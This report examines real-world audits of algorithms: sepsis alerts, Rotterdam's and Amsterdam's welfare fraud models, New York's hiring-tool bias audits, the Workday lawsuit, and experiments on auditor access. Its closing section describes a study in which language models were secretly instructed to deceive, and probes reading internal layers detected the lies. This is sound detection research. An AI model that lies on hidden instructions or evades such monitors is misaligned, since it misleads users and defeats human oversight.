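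The ground truth may hide other disparities. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, counts only patients for whom staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the tests leave out cases that doctors overlooked. These missed cases may be more common in some groups. Alerts can also distort the record by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which meets part of the definition. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided this by hiding the scores from staff.

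### Local tests, shared laboratories and federal rules

Patel and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test a model on its own patients, as do Wong, Currey and colleagues. Mass General Brigham did this by running the model silently for five and a half months before deciding whether to use it. Many hospitals skip this step, and small ones may have too few cases to learn much from it. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals recorded 102 sepsis cases between them in that period. That is too few to distinguish even a 20% miss rate from a 40% one, because the comparison takes about 80 cases in each group of patients.

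One proposed remedy is shared assurance laboratories, which would hold records from many hospitals and test algorithms on them for everyone, somewhat as NIST does with its secret photographs. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, has promoted a network of them. Pooled records would help most with comparisons between groups, which need the most cases. But a laboratory cannot reproduce a hospital's threshold, its blood-test routine or its doctors' habits. And if an algorithm is trained locally, each hospital ends up with a different model from the one the laboratory tested.

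A 2024 federal regulation known as HTI-1 required developers of certified health record software to give hospitals a standard description of any predictive model they supplied, covering its inputs, output, training data and tests for validity and fairness. A hospital could learn from the description whether a score predicts illness or cost. The regulation did not require an outside test, and a developer without one could state that the information was unavailable. The descriptions were for users of the software, not the public. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement, which would leave hospitals to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

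The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before a medical device goes on sale, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that sepsis alarm software did not qualify for the exemption. It revised the guidance in January 2026 to regulate decision support less strictly in general. FDA review happens before a hospital chooses its threshold or retrains a model, so it cannot replace testing at the hospital.

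A 2024 anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Checking inputs would not have revealed the racial disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the score they studied did not use race and the bias came from the outcome it predicted.

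## Welfare fraud scoring: evaluations with the model and its training data

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, which gave them both white-box and outside-the-box access. Unlike ProPublica in its study of COMPAS, the journalists could see everything the model used, but they did not know who had broken the rules.

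From 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and stopped the benefits of hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. People under investigation could have to hand over bank statements or undergo a home visit, in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

### How the journalists got the files

The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them a working model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe nearly two years of requests and negotiations in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city first released the code it had used to train the model, a list of the variables with their relative importance, its own performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists, and later released the model itself.

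The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts showing the distribution of each variable instead. The charts came in a web file whose source code contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it until publication, relying on an exemption for journalism in European data protection law.

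### How the model scored people

The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). The model used 315 variables for each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and language skills, as well as caseworkers' comments, some about physical appearance.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number based on the results. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked all recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people from the top of the list. The journalists counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city's own code did.

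Because each tree combines several questions, being a parent might raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all. The city's list showed how much each variable mattered overall, but not how it would change a particular person's score, so the journalists used the model to score individual people.

### Changing one characteristic at a time

The journalists found that women in the training data scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but the two groups also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone recorded as a man and the other with everyone recorded as a woman, and scored both. The gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences had been hiding part of the effect. With only sex changed, the model rated people as high risk 1.25 times as often when they were recorded as women.

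The same test reduced the gap for parents. Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from characteristics that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

About 20 variables concerned language. The model flagged people 2.2 times as often when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor in the data as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

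The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. When they gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man. They built these profiles from characteristics they already knew raised or lowered scores, so the figure describes an extreme case.

Changing a record can also produce an unlikely combination of details, such as a person over 60 with a small child. To avoid this, Braun and colleagues identified more than 130 rules linking the variables and changed linked variables together. They repeated the tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

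### What only the training data could show

The profile tests required only realistic records and a way to run the model. Access to the training data also showed how little evidence some of the scores were based on. Only 52 people in the data (0.4%) were under 27, although that age group made up 6.9% of the city's welfare recipients. A representative sample would have included about 880. Age affected the scores more than any other variable, and being young raised them. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have noticed that young people scored high, but not that the training data included so few of them.

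City documents also showed that about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients whom the city picked at random. Many of those not picked at random had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips were more accurate than other methods and more often concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with rule-breaking even if men broke the rules just as often. The journalists could not tell which groups these selection methods had affected.

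In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, that suggests a rate of about 32% for the model, so about two in three of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

The city withheld the outcome of each investigation, again citing privacy, so the journalists could not calculate false positive or false negative rates for any group. Their results show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong about women more often than about men. The figure of 1.25 therefore cannot be compared with the error rates that ProPublica calculated for COMPAS.

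### Rotterdam's reply and an earlier warning

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and said it had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model. Its code included a check for over-representation by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city was working on a replacement for the model and declined to share details.

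Two years before the journalists published, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and paused the model that year. The journalists' main contribution was therefore to measure the effects, although the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits their investigation with forcing the suspension.

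### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find problems in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

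The city sought a lot of outside advice. The consultancy Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, warning that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off.

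When journalists asked for the documents in January 2023, the city complied at once. It could not legally share applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports could therefore calculate the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam. For the original model, they were:

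| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose to equalise the second, the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch group did not need investigating (about 40%, against 53% of the Dutch group). If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, its false positive rate, the share flagged among people who did not need investigating, would still have been 34%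 for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

### From the test data to live use

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women, whereas the city found that its caseworkers' decisions had led to more wrongful investigations of women and Dutch nationals.

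To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. On the test applications, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so only the journalists' tests revealed this.

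The corrected model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot between June and August 2023. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more applications for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones.

Amsterdam's model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Rotterdam's training data had a similar imbalance, but officials there chose people from the top of a ranking, so inflated scores did not increase the number of investigations. Amsterdam flagged everyone above a fixed threshold of 0.56, and could have flagged fewer people by raising it.

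The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause. The data scientists had tuned the correction to past cases, and the pilot's applicants may have differed from those. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the women's rate would have been 22% higher. With no underlying difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

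Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased, went back to screening applications. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

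The journalists had to trust the city's counts. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed slightly from those in its published bias report.

### What public auditors can demand

Journalists depend on an agency's cooperation or on freedom-of-information law. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, has a legal right to all the information it needs, including confidential information, according to its *Position and powers*. It can therefore examine systems whose operators would refuse a journalist access.

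In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) assessed nine government algorithms, and only three met all its basic requirements. One of the three alerts municipalities to possible irregularities in welfare payments. The police did not check their crime prediction system for bias, and the agency responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court deliberately chose algorithms it considered risky, according to its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The failure rate therefore does not apply to government algorithms in general.

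The Court scored how well each agency managed its risks in areas such as responsibility, data, privacy and security. It established that the police had not looked for bias, but this kind of review does not measure how biased a system is. Running a system can reveal faults that the paperwork does not show. The research institute TNO examined a welfare algorithm used by the municipality of Nissewaard and found that the same input could produce different results. The municipality stopped using the algorithm, according to a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament.

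The Court also has limited capacity. Its annual audit examines three algorithms, according to Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, and found that about half had no proper risk assessment, as DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported. At three a year, it would need more than 140 years to examine all 433. In May 2026 the Court called for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses to check strategic goods in transit, in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026).

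Utrecht's city audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, found in December 2025 that staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms (*Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’*, 2025).

### Gaming, privacy and other reasons for secrecy

Officials often argue that fraudsters would exploit a published model. According to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, when campaigners asked about SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, the ministry replied that "lawbreakers would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate".

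Gaming is a reasonable concern when a model uses information that people can easily falsify and officials cannot easily check. The concern applies poorly to much of the Rotterdam model, which uses traits people can't change, such as age and native language. It is stronger for Amsterdam's model, which used some facts that applicants report themselves, such as their assets. Amsterdam released its code and documentation, and neither published account mentions any gaming, but this is weak evidence because the pilot lasted only three months. The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish a model, but it doesn't justify withholding the model from an auditor who keeps it confidential.

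Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding records. The Rotterdam file had no names, but hundreds of details about one person could still identify them. Amsterdam showed that a city can protect its records and still let outsiders measure error rates. Rotterdam could have done the same with its investigation results. It also refused to say what share of its welfare recipients had a migration background, a figure that would not have identified anyone.

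Authorities also cite intellectual property as a reason to withhold their models, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam released its model even though it had built it with help from the consultancy Accenture. Braun and colleagues suggest that agencies also fear for their reputation if an audit goes badly.

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, had refused to release the code of the model it was using, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model it had put into use that month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature du Net is a digital rights group that is suing the agency with other organisations. Five days later the agency was still defending secrecy in court, according to the group's court filing, *Mémoire en observations*. The agency's own *Note explicative datamining* also weakens the argument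 about gaming. It explains that nearly all the agency's checks look for mistakes in declarations, not fraud, and people who make honest mistakes are not trying to evade detection.

Anyone can now see how much each characteristic raises a French claimant's score, but not how often the model is wrong for each group. According to the filing, an internal study from 2025 found that single parents, especially single mothers, were over-represented among the top 5% of scores. The agency disputes that the study is reliable. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (April 2026), the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, criticised the agency's evaluation of how automation affects the people it targets. The campaigners want the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to refer their case to the EU's Court of Justice.

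## Hiring tools in New York City: a mandatory bias audit

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. In the welfare cases, by contrast, outsiders learned about the models by requesting files, negotiating with officials or going to court.

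### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. To qualify, a tool must use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interpreted that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

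Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations. One that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit, but one that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not. DCWP adopted this definition in April 2023 after two drafts, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the rules. Campaigners had warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, while companies wanted to keep it.

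A covered employer must commission an audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

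New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An independent auditor has no financial stake in the employer or in the tool's success, although the client usually pays the auditor's fee. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool if it publishes the result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

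### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool advances, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. The result is the impact ratio, which is 1 when the two rates are equal. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60.

This measure comes from American employment law. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and an employer below that level may have to justify its selection method. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold and does not require employers to justify a low ratio.

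The calculation needs no ground truth, which makes an audit practical because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job. For the same reason, the ratio can't show whether a tool picks good candidates. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 could do the job well. One tool advances every suitable candidate, while another advances 300 people at random from each group. Both tools have a ratio of 1.

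| | Accurate tool, A | Accurate tool, B | Random tool, A | Random tool, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 500 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable, and advanced | 300 | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| Suitable, but rejected | 0 | 0 | 150 | 210 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With the accurate tool, the gap is entirely due to 200 unsuitable people from A who got through. The random tool rejects half of A's suitable candidates and 70% of B's, but audits of the two tools would report the same figures. A tool that picked from all candidates at random, regardless of group, would have a ratio close to 1, the best possible result.

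Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that neither this measure nor the city's earlier proposal, which compared average scores, can reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but a simple example supports their argument. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, the selection rates are 18% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.11.

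### Missing labels, pooled records and invented applicants

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

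In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information. The city's rules forbid auditors to infer these labels, for example from names, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that this still happened. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split between men and women.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing labels could change the results. If x applicants have no label and all of them belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies in this range:

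selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Here "selected" and "applicants" count only the group's labelled members. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80, and there are 50 unlabelled applicants. If all 50 are women, the women's selection rate could be from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them the tool advanced, and the ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.20.

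On this assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. Auditors could narrow the range if they reported how many unlabelled applicants the tool advanced, which the law does not require. If the tool advanced 22 of the 50 in the example and the men's rate stayed at 50%, the women's ratio would be between 0.63 and 1.02.

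Auditors may also combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first advances 50 of each, and the second advances 50 men and 30 women. Together they advance 50% of men and 40% of women, so both can publish a ratio of 0.80, although the second employer's own ratio is 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and thought these probably came from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

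When there are too few real applicants, the law lets auditors use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In some cases, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. With enough invented applicants, this almost guarantees an impact ratio near 1, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

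These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the definition doesn't cover. The students may also have missed some documents, and they could not see notices emailed to applicants because they did not apply for jobs. But an employer might also be unaware of the law, or have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. An outsider cannot tell which of these explanations applies, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

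The researchers also wrote to the employers and received 26 replies. Twenty-three employers said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work.

Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the interview study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor result, because fines could total at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while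 a low published ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the difference from the earlier result, 9 of 386 ratios, may come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. All the low ratios in the later study were for groups defined by race, alone or combined with sex. These groups are often small, so some of the low ratios may be due to chance. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some unreliable figures but mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the published results.

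### What the auditors could obtain

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audit system. Many said data was hard to get. The law places duties on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the records, and the auditor has no legal right to them. Vendors cited trade secrets and the sensitivity of the data, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access.

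The rules also leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules contain almost no guidance on sampling. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results".

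The interviewees disagreed about independence. Some advised clients on reducing bias in the tools they audited, while others thought an auditor should only assess. A few early audits were done in-house, on the grounds that another department counted as independent. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on auditors having a financial stake in the employer.

The audits had some benefits inside companies. Interviewees said the process made clients document their systems and discuss bias, sometimes for the first time. According to one auditor, some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem.

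### The state's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in December 2025, called it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer in question. Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because applicants rarely know whether a tool has scored them.

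DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. All 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the city's review left out the employers that had published nothing.

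Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the most frequent auditors under the law, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. By their account, DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints correctly, monitor the annual deadline and consult the city's technology office more often. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

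DCWP has barely looked for non-compliance, so the lack of evidence that it is widespread is weak reassurance. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement and not to assume that an audit from a vendor met the law's requirements. It suggested having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which would also keep any faults they found out of public view.

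### Access through a lawsuit

In Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit that began in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's applicant recommendation system discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Local Law 144 would not require Workday itself to commission an audit, and an audit would not cover age or disability. A lawsuit can target the vendor directly, and plaintiffs can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to demand data from the company.

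In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which let Mobley invite other applicants to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Far more could potentially do so, since Workday told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

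The claim relies on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The order made private lawsuits more important. Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

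The plaintiffs have not obtained everything they need through discovery. The court has limited bias testing and the disclosure of applicants' data, according to the law firm Duane Morris. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to dissolve the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. In its filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that the discovery data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Members of the collective could supply their own ages, but federal age discrimination law protects only people aged 40 or over, so there would be no younger group for comparison.

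Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, and their experiences can't show how often each kind of employer rejects older applicants compared with younger ones.

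The company also argues that each customer configures the features differently, so the court would have to judge each job separately. If that is true, it is also a reason to distrust the pooled audits that New York accepts. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

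## Experiments on how much access an evaluator needs

ProPublica had only COMPAS scores and public records, while the journalists in Rotterdam had the whole model. But the cases also differed in almost every other way, so we can't tell from them how much access mattered. Researchers have tried to find out through experiments that give evaluators the same task with different levels of access.

### The argument against black-box audits

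Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every input.

They argue that several tasks need more access for this reason. One is searching for rare failures. An evaluator who has the parameters can calculate how a small change to an input would move the output, and use this to adjust the input towards a failure. Many black-box search methods are slower approximations of the same calculation. Another is finding abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. A little further training can bring these abilities back, so an evaluator needs to be able to retrain the model.

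White-box access might also help to rule a fault out. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box access only lets the evaluator compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, while white-box access also lets them check whether the model's internal numerical values differ with the user's politics. If the values don't differ, the model has no basis for pandering, which is stronger evidence than a long run of even-handed answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading these values are still imperfect, so they might miss a difference.

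They also want evaluators to see training data and documentation. Audits of widely used public datasets, for example, found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they did not measure how much more an auditor would find with deeper access.

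### Varying access, queries and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this directly. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task, so that they could repeat the same audit thousands of times with different resources. Their first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

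1. They trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no predictions from five invented inputs, one of which was the person's group. They rewarded some models for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps.
2. They measured each model's true gap on 10,000 cases.
3. They gave the probe a model's responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the final predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, then the values inside the model's three internal layers, one at a time.
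4. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the models, telling it the true gaps, and tested it on 253 models it had not seen.
5. They did this for 100 combinations of access, queries and probe size, with 64 runs of each.

More access to the model's internals cut the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries.

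The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. If the model's output is positive for about half of each group, the estimate has a standard error of 0.10 after 100 queries and 0.01 after 10,000. When an auditor can make many queries, internal access can add little to the estimate.

Like the comparison of selection rates in New York's hiring audits, this gap can be measured without ground truth. False positive and false negative rates do require ground truth, but they are also averages calculated from outputs, so the same reasoning should apply to them. Access to the inside of a model does not provide missing diagnoses or arrest records, which is why the journalists in Rotterdam could not calculate error rates.

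Internal access mattered far more for detecting a developer misreporting a model's answers, since probes that used only the final predictions did no better than chance.

### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four language models with public parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The largest had 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from an existing collection in which users asked whether a statement was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

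Goyal and colleagues again varied what else the probe had access to: first only the text, then a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, then internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The table shows the average AUC for distinguishing lies from honest replies.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
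| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Each further layer added at most 0.01 to the score, so an auditor would have gained little by demanding access to all of them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These averages combine very different results for individual models. With only the text, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access raised it by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral's model was also an exception because more transcripts could make up for missing internal layers. A rule on access based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

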